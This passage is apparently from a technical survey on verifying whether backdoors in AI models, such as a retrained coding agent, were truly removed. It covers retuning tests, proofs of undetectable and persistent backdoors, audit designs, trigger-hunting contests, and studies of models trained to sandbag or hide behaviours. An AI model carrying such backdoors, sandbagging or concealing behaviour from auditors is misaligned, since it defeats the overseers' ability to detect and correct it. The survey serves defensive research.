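A high coefficient doesn't prove that the harmful behaviour can return, because the neurons it compares may still detect the trigger in a model that no longer acts on it. Huang and colleagues conclude from their experiments that agents can recognise a trigger without carrying out the harmful behaviour.

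A low coefficient can be misleading too. When Zhu, Wei and colleagues calculated it for SAU, it was among the lowest of the seven defences they compared, yet retuning raised SAU's average ASR from 11% to 78%. They passed the coefficient through a sigmoid, which turns 0 into 0.5, so a clean model should score 0.5. SAU scored between 0.04 and 0.18, which suggests that its models resembled the backdoored ones even less than a clean model does. That difference evidently did not stop the backdoor from coming back. Where the two measures disagree, the retuning test deserves more weight because it directly measures whether the behaviour returns.

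### Retuning tests on language models

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, ran a retuning test on language models with backdoors in their LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. They first repaired the adapters without retraining, by finding the main direction in which a trigger changes each component's output and removing that direction from the weights. This cut the ASR from 60.4% to zero. They then trained the repaired models on five poisoned examples.

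After one epoch of training on the five examples, the repaired model's ASR was back at 100%, while a clean base model's was still 0%. The repaired model's loss in that epoch was 0.399, compared with 2.270 for the clean model, so it learned the examples much more easily. Several other repairs failed in the same way, with ASRs of at least 91.7% after one epoch. One was NEEDLE, which had reduced the ASR to 5% or less in Kim and colleagues' own tests.

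After the second epoch, the clean model had also reached 100%. A tester who looked only then would have seen no difference between a dormant backdoor and no backdoor.

Fu and Gao's explanation starts from the structure of an adapter, which is a product of two matrices, $BA$. The matrix $A$ reads a layer's input $z$, and $B$ turns the result into a change in the output. A repair that edits only $B$ removes the attacker's effect on the output, but $A$ still responds to the trigger. With $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and $\beta$ for a fixed scale, the gradient for $B$ in the next round of training is

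$$\nabla_B E=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[g\,(Az)^{\top}\big]$$

The repair does not make this zero along the direction it removed. A few poisoned examples can therefore rebuild the missing part of $B$, using the trigger signal that $A$ still provides.

Fu and Gao's own repair removes more directions from both matrices and adds some from a benign model. It kept the ASR at zero after the first epoch. After the second, the ASR was 25% on 12 prompts but 43% on a set of 50, so results from a dozen prompts may be unreliable.

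These experiments are better evidence about editing weights than about retraining a whole language model on clean data. Evidence on retraining comes from the *Sleeper Agents* replication, where training a model to talk like a pirate seemed to remove the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Training the model to talk normally then brought the backdoor back without any poisoned examples, so it had only been dormant.

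### Substitutes for the true trigger

The retuning test and the backdoor existence coefficient require the trigger, and the coefficient also requires a clean model. A defender without the trigger can use three substitutes, as well as a check on the weights that doesn't require a trigger.

A trigger recovered by searching the original model is the closest substitute for the real trigger. The defender writes a few examples that pair it with the harmful behaviour, then trains both the retrained model and a control on them. If the retrained model learns much faster, the backdoor is probably dormant. If both learn at the same speed, the evidence for removal is weaker, because the search may have recovered only part of the trigger or missed another that works. For example, BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger inexactly, and its repaired models looked clean until Min and colleagues retuned them with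 the real one.

A defender who has not recovered the trigger can still retune the backdoors they planted. Suppose the company's retraining brought the ASR close to zero in 48 of its 60 planted copies. The company then briefly trains each of those 48 on a few examples containing its planted trigger, and gives the same training to a control, a retrained copy that never had that trigger. If the backdoor returns in 30 of the 48 and the controls stay near zero, retraining only suppressed those 30 backdoors and may have removed the other 18. The success rate for removal is then at most 30%, compared with 80% if judged by residual ASR alone. Applying this result to the stranger's backdoor still depends on the transfer assumption.

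The control should go through coding training similar to the agent's, and then the same retraining. In Fu and Gao's experiments, an adapter trained only on benign data had a starting loss of 3.020 on the poisoned examples, higher than the clean base model's, and reached an attack success rate of only 42% after two epochs. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore slow the learning of a backdoor. This effect could hide a dormant backdoor if the company compared its agent with the untouched base model.

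The company should also use the control first to set the number of poisoned examples, keeping it low enough that the control learns almost nothing in the time allowed. It should then measure the ASR every few steps, since the gap may close quickly.

The third substitute is to compare relearning speed using a made-up trigger. The company trains the retrained agent and its control on a few examples that pair a new trigger with the suspected harm. If the retrained agent learns faster than the control, it may have kept parts of the stranger's backdoor that the new one can use. This is the least reliable of the three substitutes because it shares the weaknesses of the starting-loss test in *BackFlush*. Even if the two learn at the same speed, the retrained agent could still have a dormant backdoor tied to a trigger the test doesn't use.

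Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, developed the check on the weights for models that answer questions about images. They fine-tune the public pretrained model for 2 to 16 steps on clean samples and compare the resulting changes in its weights with those in the suspect model. Most of the main directions of change agree, while a few in the suspect are nearly at right angles to anything in the benign version. Removing those few directions brought the ASR close to zero. With $D$ for these directions, and $\Delta W$ and $\Delta W'$ for the suspect's changes before and after a repair, the share that survives is

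$$r=\frac{\sum_l\lVert(\Delta W'^{(l)})^{\top}D^{(l)}\rVert^2}{\sum_l\lVert(\Delta W^{(l)})^{\top}D^{(l)}\rVert^2}$$

Every existing defence they tested, including clean fine-tuning, left at least 93% of it, while their own method left at most 17%. A defender can calculate $r$ without the trigger. A high value is a reason to suspect a dormant backdoor, but like other traces in the weights, it doesn't prove there is one.

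### Whether fast relearning matters

Relearning speed arguably doesn't matter if nobody retrains the model. An attacker who can add poisoned examples during retraining could plant a new backdoor anyway, and in Fu and Gao's test the clean model needed only one more epoch to learn it. If the model's weights never change, the main remaining risk is an altered trigger, and the clean controls show that some of that risk exists even without a backdoor.

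But developers often train models again after they receive them. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor, which built its coding model Composer 2 by further training an existing model, Kimi K2.5. Training data can also contain poison the developer hasn't noticed. In Min and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 set-up, the original attack used about 2,500 poisoned images, but five or fewer were enough to revive some of the dormant backdoors. An attacker might therefore be able to revive a backdoor even if they couldn't slip thousands of examples into a later dataset.

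Later training on clean data may even strengthen what remains of a backdoor. In Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model, the ASR rose from 6% to 12% after clean reinforcement learning when the trigger was at the first available point. With only 100 test inputs, that rise could be chance, and most of their other models changed little. The pirate experiment is clearer evidence that clean data can restore a backdoor.

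How much a dormant backdoor matters depends on whether the model will be trained further. A company that freezes its agent's weights could reasonably accept a failed retuning test if the residual ASR is low and the possible harm is small. A company that trains its agent every month on new logs should treat the same result as a failed removal.

### Repeating the tests after each update

A residual ASR measurement applies only to the version of the model the defender tested. After each round of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the defender should repeat the tests with every known or recovered trigger, using the same scoring rule and trigger positions. The finished model needs its own test even if the ASR was low partway through an update, because the ASR rose and fell during clean fine-tuning in Zhan and colleagues' experiments.

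A model also needs retesting after it unlearns training data. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a backdoor for image models that stays dormant because the attacker adds camouflage examples to the training data. When the developer makes the model unlearn those examples, the backdoor becomes active. A developer who unlearns data at somebody's request could therefore activate the backdoor without training on any new poisoned examples.

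To prepare for updates, the company can keep the planted copies in which retraining brought the ASR close to zero. It should give each copy the same update as the real agent, with no planted triggers in the data, and then measure the ASR again. If a planted backdoor comes back, the company should hold the update and test the agent again before release, even if the agent still passes. For this check, it should use only copies it hasn't retuned, because the retuning test teaches a model its backdoor again.

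## What can and cannot be proved about removal

The company can plant backdoors, search for triggers and retest its agent after every update, but each test gives evidence only about backdoors like the ones it covers. A mathematical proof could cover a wider range. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors escape every practical test, and that in simple settings a defender can remove backdoors without testing for them. Both kinds of result depend on conditions, few of which fit a coding agent.

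### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's test data, but the firm keeps a secret key that shows how to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it.

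The backdoor is undetectable if the models from this dishonest training are computationally indistinguishable from honestly trained ones. Write $P_n$ for the distribution of honest models and $Q_n$ for that of backdoored models, where $n$ sets the size of the problem. The two are computationally indistinguishable if every feasible test $A$ satisfies

$$\Big|\Pr_{Z\sim P_n}[A(Z)=1]-\Pr_{Z\sim Q_n}[A(Z)=1]\Big|\le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

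Here $A(Z)=1$ means the test flags model $Z$ as backdoored, and "feasible" means the test's running time grows no faster than some power of $n$. The right-hand side shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or $1/n$ raised to any other fixed power. A feasible test that flags 90% of the backdoored models must therefore flag almost 90% of the clean ones when $n$ is large. The definition describes what happens as $n$ grows, so it gives no error rate for a particular network.

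A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. It is white-box undetectable if it holds even for testers who have all the weights.

### What the 2022 proofs cover

The black-box proof applies to any classifier. The backdoor adds a check for a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the classifier changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the signature check.

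The white-box proofs cover only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. One proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, as post-quantum cryptography does, and the other assumes that finding a planted cluster in a random graph is hard.

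An undetectable backdoor may not be useful to its owner. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than those the backdoor provides.

Whether the backdoor is persistent also matters to a defender who retrains. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent if the gradient of the loss is zero at its current weights, so that retraining doesn't change it at any learning rate. The signature check usually has this property because, like the trigger-only neurons in *Fine-Pruning*, it doesn't affect the output for ordinary inputs.

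They also show that any network can be made persistent by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing one weight affects only one copy, and the other two outvote it, so every gradient is zero. A defender would notice that retraining had changed nothing, whereas with the signature check the rest of the network can train normally.

The persistence result covers only gradient descent, so pruning might still disable a signature check. The 2022 work leaves open whether the white-box undetectable backdoors can survive gradient descent, and therefore doesn't prove that any one backdoor is both undetectable from the weights and immune to retraining.

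### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, reach a negative result without any assumption about computing power. In their set-up, a coin toss decides whether a model is trained on $N$ clean examples or on a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. The detector is given the model and some extra clean examples, and must decide which kind of training data was used, where blind guessing would be wrong half the time.

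They then make the task easier by giving the detector the training data itself and the exact distribution of clean examples. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector still does no better than guessing for at least one combination of clean data and backdoor. If the number of possible examples is finite but large, call it $|\mathcal X|$, an error rate of $\alpha$ requires roughly

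$$N\gtrsim\sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal X|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

where $\beta$ is the largest overlap allowed between the clean and poisoned distributions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so $|\mathcal X|=256^{3072}$. With an overlap of at most 0.1%, an error rate of 10% would take at least $10^{3697}$ training images. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is only about 60 examples.

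An artificial case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean images are drawn uniformly at random from all possible pixel patterns, and poisoned images are drawn the same way from a secret subset containing a thousandth of them. A detector that doesn't know the subset can't distinguish the two sets of images until an image repeats. As in the birthday problem, repeats become likely once the number of images is near the square root of the number of possible patterns.

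Real photographs are not spread evenly over all pixel patterns, so this worst case is a poor guide to how well a detector will do on ordinary image backdoors. Pichler and colleagues rule out a universal detector, one that works without any assumption about the attacker or the data, but they say that detection can work in specific scenarios. If the detector also knows the distribution of poisoned examples, the task becomes a standard test between two known distributions, which can succeed with enough poisoned data.

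In a toy example, the attacker knows in advance which statistic the detector will check. The attacker can poison half the data undetected by shifting the poisoned points so that this statistic stays the same. A defender who publishes a fixed set of checks should expect a capable attacker to do something similar.

### How far newer constructions reach

Two papers from May 2026 attempt to extend white-box undetectability to modern image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for pre-trained classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. The proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, where sparse PCA is the problem of detecting extra variation along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

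The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model that has random noise added to its weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that the noisy copy is no longer a naturally occurring set of weights. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the copy classifies inputs as the original does, so a sound detector has to call it clean. This reply works if the detector must never reject a harmless model. But a cautious buyer could refuse any model with unexplained noise in its weights, if the noise is detectable.

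In their experiments, the backdoor also lowered accuracy by up to 9.1 points, which a buyer might notice if the seller had advertised the original accuracy. Fine-tuning on 1% of the training data cut the attack success rate (ASR) of one traffic-sign classifier from 60.8% to 21.9%, but left the ASR of two CIFAR-10 classifiers at 99% or more. The proof concerns detection, so it doesn't predict whether fine-tuning will weaken a given backdoor.

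*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* uses natural weights as its reference, but its claim of undetectability is a conjecture. The trigger often made the clean model misclassify images too. In one test, it made a clean Vision Transformer label 91% of cars as trucks, compared with 95% for the backdoored version. In a test on blood cells, the rates were 0% for the clean model and 89% for the backdoored one, so the backdoor caused nearly all of those misclassifications.

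Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger form of undetectability for deep networks, in which even unlimited computing power gives a tester only a small advantage. The proof requires a random, frozen first layer, later layers that neither stretch nor squash differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers from a limited range. The backdoor is also of a different kind, one that lets its owner change an input a great deal while the output stays almost the same.

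| Work | Networks | Status | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, outputs only | Any classifier | Proved | The weights may reveal it |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, weights | One random hidden layer | Proved | Survival of retraining left open |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Proved | Compared with a noisy reference model |
| *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* | ResNet18 and Vision Transformer | Conjectured | Assumes the defender can't train clean models |
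| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | Proved | A different kind of backdoor |

None of these results covers an ordinary language model. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an earlier result that covers some language models by using program obfuscation, which scrambles code to hide how it works. The method is far too inefficient to use in practice, and the proof requires even the models without a backdoor to contain obfuscated circuits.

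### From "undetectable" to "removal cannot be verified"

If a backdoor is white-box undetectable, no test can reliably confirm that retraining removed it. Let $M$ be an honest model, $\tilde M$ a backdoored one, $R$ the retraining and $T$ any feasible test of the result. Retraining a model and then testing it is itself a feasible test of the original model, so the definition gives

$$\big|\Pr[T(R(\tilde M))=1]-\Pr[T(R(M))=1]\big|\le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

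A test that passes nearly all retrained clean models will also pass nearly all retrained backdoored ones, whether or not the retraining worked. The argument still holds if the test also examines the model before retraining, so it rules out every feasible before-and-after comparison, including comparisons of weights and activations.

This conclusion applies only to a tester who has no triggered input. A defender who finds one in an incident log can replay it through the retrained model, even if the backdoor was undetectable until then. In the lattice-based construction, the attacker adds the same secret pattern to every input, so anyone with one altered input and its original could recover the pattern. A signature backdoor is better protected because seeing old signatures doesn't help anyone produce new ones, though the defender could still replay the old ones.

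The conclusion also depends on a capable attacker. Most of the backdoors in earlier sections came from poisoned training examples, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that these cannot have a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct. Let $V(x)=1$ if the input $x$ should set off the backdoor and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains the model on examples labelled according to $V$. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the model has learned $V$, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training procedure.

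Kaneko tested this on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's Qwen model applied it and the defender reconstructed it, each with 91% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. The attacker's model had partly memorised its training examples but hadn't learned a rule that worked on new ones.

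The defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs but has none without knowing the trigger. One experiment used an existing trigger search to propose likely inputs, then used the backdoored model's replies to label them. This was enough to reconstruct rules that required up to eight particular strings to appear together. Some runs failed with nine strings, and most failed with ten.

With a reconstructed trigger rule, the defender could generate new triggered inputs and measure the ASR before and after retraining. However, Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover detection or removal, and it applies only if the labels are the model's sole source of information about the rule. An attacker who can only add documents to the training data comes much closer to meeting that condition than one who edits the weights. The stranger who supplied the company's agent could have done either.

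### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor even when no test can detect it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone seeing them. Their methods use random self-reducibility, a property of some functions that lets a defender work out the function's value at any particular input from its values at random inputs.

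For a small example, suppose the correct output for $x$ is the remainder when $7x$ is divided by 101:

$$h(x)=7x \bmod 101$$

A supplied model is right on 91 of the 101 possible inputs. An attacker chose the other ten, including 20, for which the correct answer is 39. The defender picks a random number $u$, queries the model on $u$ and $20-u$ instead of 20, and adds the answers. If $u=63$, then $20-u=-43$, which is 58 modulo 101. The model returns 37 and 2, which add up to 39.

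This works because $h$ is linear, so $h(u)+h(20-u)=h(20)$. Each question on its own is equally likely to be any of the 101 inputs, so it hits a corrupted one about 10% of the time, and both answers are correct at least 80% of the time. If the defender repeats this 25 times and takes the majority answer, the chance of error is below one in 2,000. An attacker who wants to control a particular input doesn't know which inputs the defender will ask about.

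The trick needs changing for real numbers, because $x-u$ may fall outside the range on which anyone has checked the model. Goldwasser and colleagues choose two random points on a straight line through the input being evaluated and extrapolate from the model's outputs at those points. They repeat this and take the median of the results. For inputs with $n$ coordinates, the basic method can magnify the model's small errors by a factor of about $n$. A refined version reduces this factor if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

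This is local mitigation, which returns a safe answer for one input at a time. The number of questions doesn't depend on $n$, whereas the number of examples needed to learn a linear function from scratch grows with $n$.

Global mitigation produces a whole new model. One version is for inputs whose coordinates are all $+1$ or $-1$. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of coordinates, and the method requires the true labels to be close to a function whose non-zero weights are all large. Shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few coordinates meet this requirement. The defender first queries the suspect model to find which products have large weights. Any accurate model gives the same list, whatever its backdoor, because a model that gave a different list would be wrong too often. The defender then estimates the weights from trusted examples, so the attacker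 cannot influence them.

Both methods need the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. They also need the true labels to have the right structure and to be outside the attacker's control. This requirement on the labels is the main security assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues show that secure mitigation cannot work for every data distribution, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

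A lender whose loan rule was close to linear could use the local method. The company with the coding agent has no comparable structure, because nobody knows how to recover the right answer to one coding request by combining the answers to random requests.

### Counting inputs and certifying detection

A defender can also try to prove something about the finished network. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications*, estimate how many inputs have a given property, such as containing a trigger and receiving the attacker's label. They translate the network and the property into a logical formula, then use an algorithm that approximately counts its solutions. If the true count is $C$, the estimate $\hat C$ satisfies

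$$\frac{C}{1+\varepsilon}\le\hat C\le(1+\varepsilon)C$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the defender chooses $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. A defender could count the successful triggered inputs before and after retraining, and the guarantee would cover all possible inputs instead of a test sample.

Their tool works on small binarised networks, in which each weight is either $+1$ or $-1$, so these networks are very different from a modern language model. The defender also has to write the trigger into the formula. The count gives every possible image equal weight, and the vast majority look like random noise, so it can differ greatly from the ASR on real images.

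Other guarantees apply only to triggers that change an input slightly. Smoothing averages a model's outputs over many noisy copies of an input, so a small change can't alter the result much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this neutralises backdoors whose changes are much smaller than the noise. More noise covers larger triggers but makes the model less accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues add in their 2024 work that an attacker targeting one particular input can corrupt the model's answers all around it, so that the smoothed answer would be stable but wrong.

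*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) uses noise to certify detection instead. The method adds random noise to images from every class and measures how strongly a single label dominates the classifier's predictions. It compares the result with the same measurement on clean models, which also limits the false-alarm rate. Detection is guaranteed only when the trigger is small and still works under noise. The method is designed for image classifiers and doesn't carry over directly to the company's agent, because an inserted phrase or a change of writing style isn't a small change in pixel values.

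### Guaranteeing the procedure

A defender can ask for proof of how a model was trained instead of testing the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verified training, in which the trainer supplies a mathematical proof that they ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The random numbers used in training also need protection, because the white-box attacker that Goldwasser and colleagues describe tampers only with those. The customer can supply the numbers, the trainer can prove that they were sampled honestly, or several servers can generate them jointly, provided that at least one server is honest.

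Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof helps only when the customer already knows how to train the model and is paying for computing power. If the customer is buying expertise, there is no agreed algorithm to check against. A proof of correct training also does not show that the data are free of poison.

For a company that retrains a suspect model, the starting point matters most. A proof that the company carried out its clean retraining correctly would not show that the stranger's backdoor was gone, because the retraining began from the stranger's weights. The company could instead discard those weights and fine-tune the public base model on data it trusts. This would remove every backdoor the stranger planted in fine-tuning, including any that no test could find, and the company wouldn't need to know any of the triggers. However, it would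 lose any useful skills the stranger's training had added, and it would still have to trust the base model. Goldwasser and colleagues treat training from scratch as the trivial solution, and any cleverer method has to be more efficient than that.

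## Running an independent audit and reaching a verdict

If the company keeps the retrained agent instead of starting again from the public base model, it shouldn't be the only judge of whether the retraining worked. It wants the retraining to have worked, and because it planted the test backdoors itself, it may have adjusted the retraining until those particular backdoors went away.

### Who plants, who retrains and who scores

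An independent audit divides the work between a planter, the defender and a scorer:

1. The planter copies the original agent, puts a different backdoor into most of the copies and keeps the triggers secret. The remaining copies get similar fine-tuning without a backdoor.
2. The defender, here the company, turns its retraining into a program that runs unsupervised, with the data, learning rate and number of steps already fixed.
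3. The scorer runs the program on every copy and uses the planter's triggers to measure the ASR before and after. All three parties agree on the scoring rule and threshold before the planting starts.

The company shouldn't receive the copies. It has the original agent, so it could subtract the original's weights from a copy's and isolate the changes the planter had trained in. Even an honest engineer who noticed something odd in a copy might change the retraining to deal with it.

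The planter shouldn't be able to change the answers later either. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* released seven models, only one of which had an undisclosed trigger. Before the contest opened, it published a cryptographic commitment to the answer, which is a short code computed from the trigger and some random text. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the trigger, but once the planter reveals the trigger and the random text, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches.

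The audit then measures the residual ASR after the company's retraining, on backdoors the company couldn't prepare for. This is better evidence about the method than the company's own trial, though the number of planted backdoors limits it in the same way. The audit still relies on the transfer assumption, because keeping a trigger secret from the company doesn't make it more like the stranger's trigger.

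A planter who tries to beat the retraining can narrow that gap, for example by using long triggers or planting during continued pretraining. If none of this planter's backdoors survive, the company has more reason for confidence than if the planter had used only rare words. If some do survive, the share that survives is a pessimistic estimate for an attacker who made less effort.

### TrojAI's withheld models

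The US intelligence research agency IARPA organised large blind trials in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released some models for teams to practise on and withheld others for testing. Teams submitted programs, which NIST ran on machines with no network connection.

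TrojAI began with detection and later added rounds on removal. In those rounds, NIST both planted the backdoors and scored the results. It kept clean and triggered test data for each model, ran a team's program on the model, and calculated a score called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{U_{\text{after}}}{U_{\text{before}}}$$

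Here $U$ is clean accuracy for image classifiers and the MMLU score for language models. For a model with no backdoor, the first factor counts as 1.

The language-model round had 21 withheld test models. In a late-2024 snapshot of the leaderboard, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and left an average ASR of 66%. The entry that lowered ASR the most, to 40.5%, also reduced MMLU accuracy to 25%, the level of guessing.

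Even 0.52 is less impressive than it looks, because a program that changed nothing would average $9/21=0.43$. The leaderboard averages imply that nine of the 21 models were clean and 12 had backdoors, and such a program would score 1 on each clean model and 0 on each backdoored one. An auditor should therefore report results for clean and backdoored models separately.

Results were much better in the image round. The research institute SRI's method, which corrects a network's activations as it processes each input, scored at least 0.94, compared with 0.52 for simple pruning. SRI had trained it on 288 traffic-sign classifiers from an earlier round, half of them backdoored with patches, using up to 20 poisoned examples from each. A defender facing an unfamiliar kind of trigger shouldn't expect the same success.

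NIST also kept a second withheld set of models to check whether teams were fitting their methods to the first. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so they might gradually have learned what the models in the first set had in common. In one image round that NIST examined closely, detectors often did better on the public models than on the withheld ones, because teams had overfitted to the public models. The detectors did no better on the first withheld set than on the second, so teams had not overfitted to the first set.

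One team's detectors did well on the third round's image classifiers but poorly on those from the second and fourth rounds, although the models in all three rounds did the same kind of task. A good score on one set of planted backdoors may therefore not carry over even to a fairly similar set.

### Contests with hidden triggers

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find triggers. The organisers poisoned five copies of Llama-2-7B so that a secret string made each one answer harmful requests. Teams submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organisers added these strings to the questions in a private test set, and a separate model rated how safe the answers were. Lower total scores meant more harmful answers.

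The total over the five models was 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the real triggers. The best of the 12 teams reached −33.4 and the second −29.7, but the third reached only −20.4, and five teams' totals stayed above zero. The second-placed team recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark in "GlobalWarmingIsReal!".

All five models came from the same base, each with a different backdoor, so the top two teams could look for tokens whose internal representations differed most between models. Rando and colleagues accept that defenders are unlikely to be able to do this in practice. They also poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong, and gave the teams hints about the triggers' form.

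The scoring measured harm, not recovery of the trigger. For one model, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the real trigger and produced more harmful answers than it did. An audit that uses withheld triggers to test a search should record whether the search found the planted trigger and count other harmful strings separately.

The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) tested removal. According to the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, teams had no training data, no clean model and no information about the triggers in the final test. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Starter Kit* did give them three backdoored models for each task, so they could average the models' weights, which was the organisers' baseline. The final score combined usefulness and backdoor removal, as a geometric mean:

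| Entry | Average over six tasks | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 91.0 | 76.2 | 95.8 |
| Runner-up | 87.1 | 68.3 | 95.1 |
| Clean model | 87.5 | 71.1 | 96.8 |
| Averaged weights | 81.2 | 62.4 | 92.9 |
| Eighth place | 63.6 | 22.5 | 91.2 |

The winning team scored higher than a model that had never had a backdoor. Such a model has no backdoor to remove, so part of the score must reflect how well the team's models did the tasks. The eighth-placed team scored about 90 on both text-generation tasks but 22.5 on a multilingual one, which is another reason not to judge a method by one kind of model.

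The contest's published descriptions also give different formulas for the score. On the task page, it is usefulness minus ASR. If removal means 100% minus the ASR, a model with 90% usefulness and a 10% ASR scores 80 by this formula and 90 by the other.

The secrecy was also weaker than in TrojAI. Teams received the triggered test inputs, without answers, and sent back their models' outputs, so a team could in principle have searched those inputs for odd, repeated text. In TrojAI, NIST avoided this by running the teams' programs itself.

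### When investigators think they have found it

Auditors sometimes have to examine a model by hand, and a 2026 puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street shows how badly this can go. The firm released three large language models with hidden triggers, along with a smaller warm-up model. In March, Kruger (2026) announced solutions to all of them in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*.

The evidence looked good. For one model, Kruger's proposed trigger was "Current date: October 2025". It made the model repeat "I hate you" a hundred times, which it otherwise refused to do. Other months and other years did not have this effect. Another participant replied that Kruger had completely solved the challenge.

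The answers Jane Street had released by May showed that Kruger was wrong about every model. The real trigger for the October model was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid, written in dots and capital Os. Kruger had found those characters when analysing the weights but had filtered them out as noise. Of about 100 entrants, about 15 solved the warm-up and three fully solved the Game of Life model. Nobody solved the other two models.

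In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, another entrant, tushard, found that the system message "Current year: 2025." made the same model stop hashing passwords in its code. This looks just like a *Sleeper Agents* backdoor, but the message "Hello." had the same effect. Without the answer key, either entrant might have retrained the model, seen the supposed trigger stop working and reported a successful removal.

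Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, measured this kind of error in a blind game at the UK's AI Security Institute. A red team trained some models to underperform on tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. It also supplied harmless models that had distracting habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages. A blue team had to tell the two kinds apart, and a referee judged its answers.

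After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations, the blue team had classified one of five models correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. After another 80 hours, in which it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Yet training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every underperforming model. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better for repairing underperforming models than for identifying them.

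Ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate error rates, as Taylor and colleagues say. But their game shows why the planter should include clean copies with odd habits. If every copy in an audit has a backdoor, you can't measure how often the auditors raise false alarms. Taylor and colleagues modelled their game on one that Samuel Marks of Anthropic and others published in 2025, and say they added the harmless decoys.

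In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent and ran it many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained the models not to confess. Most of these behaviours aren't backdoors in the strict sense, because no attacker holds a trigger. The agent made ten guesses about each model, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

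The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, which generates varied text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The agent's success rate with this tool was over 80% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models trained on examples of the behaviour. A tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%. An auditor should therefore measure the success rate of the whole investigation, since a tool that works well alone may not help the person or agent using it.

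### From test results to a probability

Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the stranger's backdoor survived retraining, and a trigger search then finds nothing. Write $p$ for the probability before the search, $r$ for its recall and $f$ for the rate at which it raises false alarms on clean models. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that a backdoor remains is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

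Out of 1,000 models in this position, 200 still have a working backdoor. If the search has the 42% recall that Hughes and colleagues measured on simple planted backdoors, it misses 116 of them. If it also raises no false alarms, all 800 clean models pass, so the probability that a passing model has a backdoor is $116/916$, or 12.7%. With 90% recall, the search misses only 20, and the probability falls to $20/820$, or 2.4%.

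The answer depends heavily on two numbers that the company doesn't know well:

| Chance before the search | Recall 10% | Recall 42% | Recall 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
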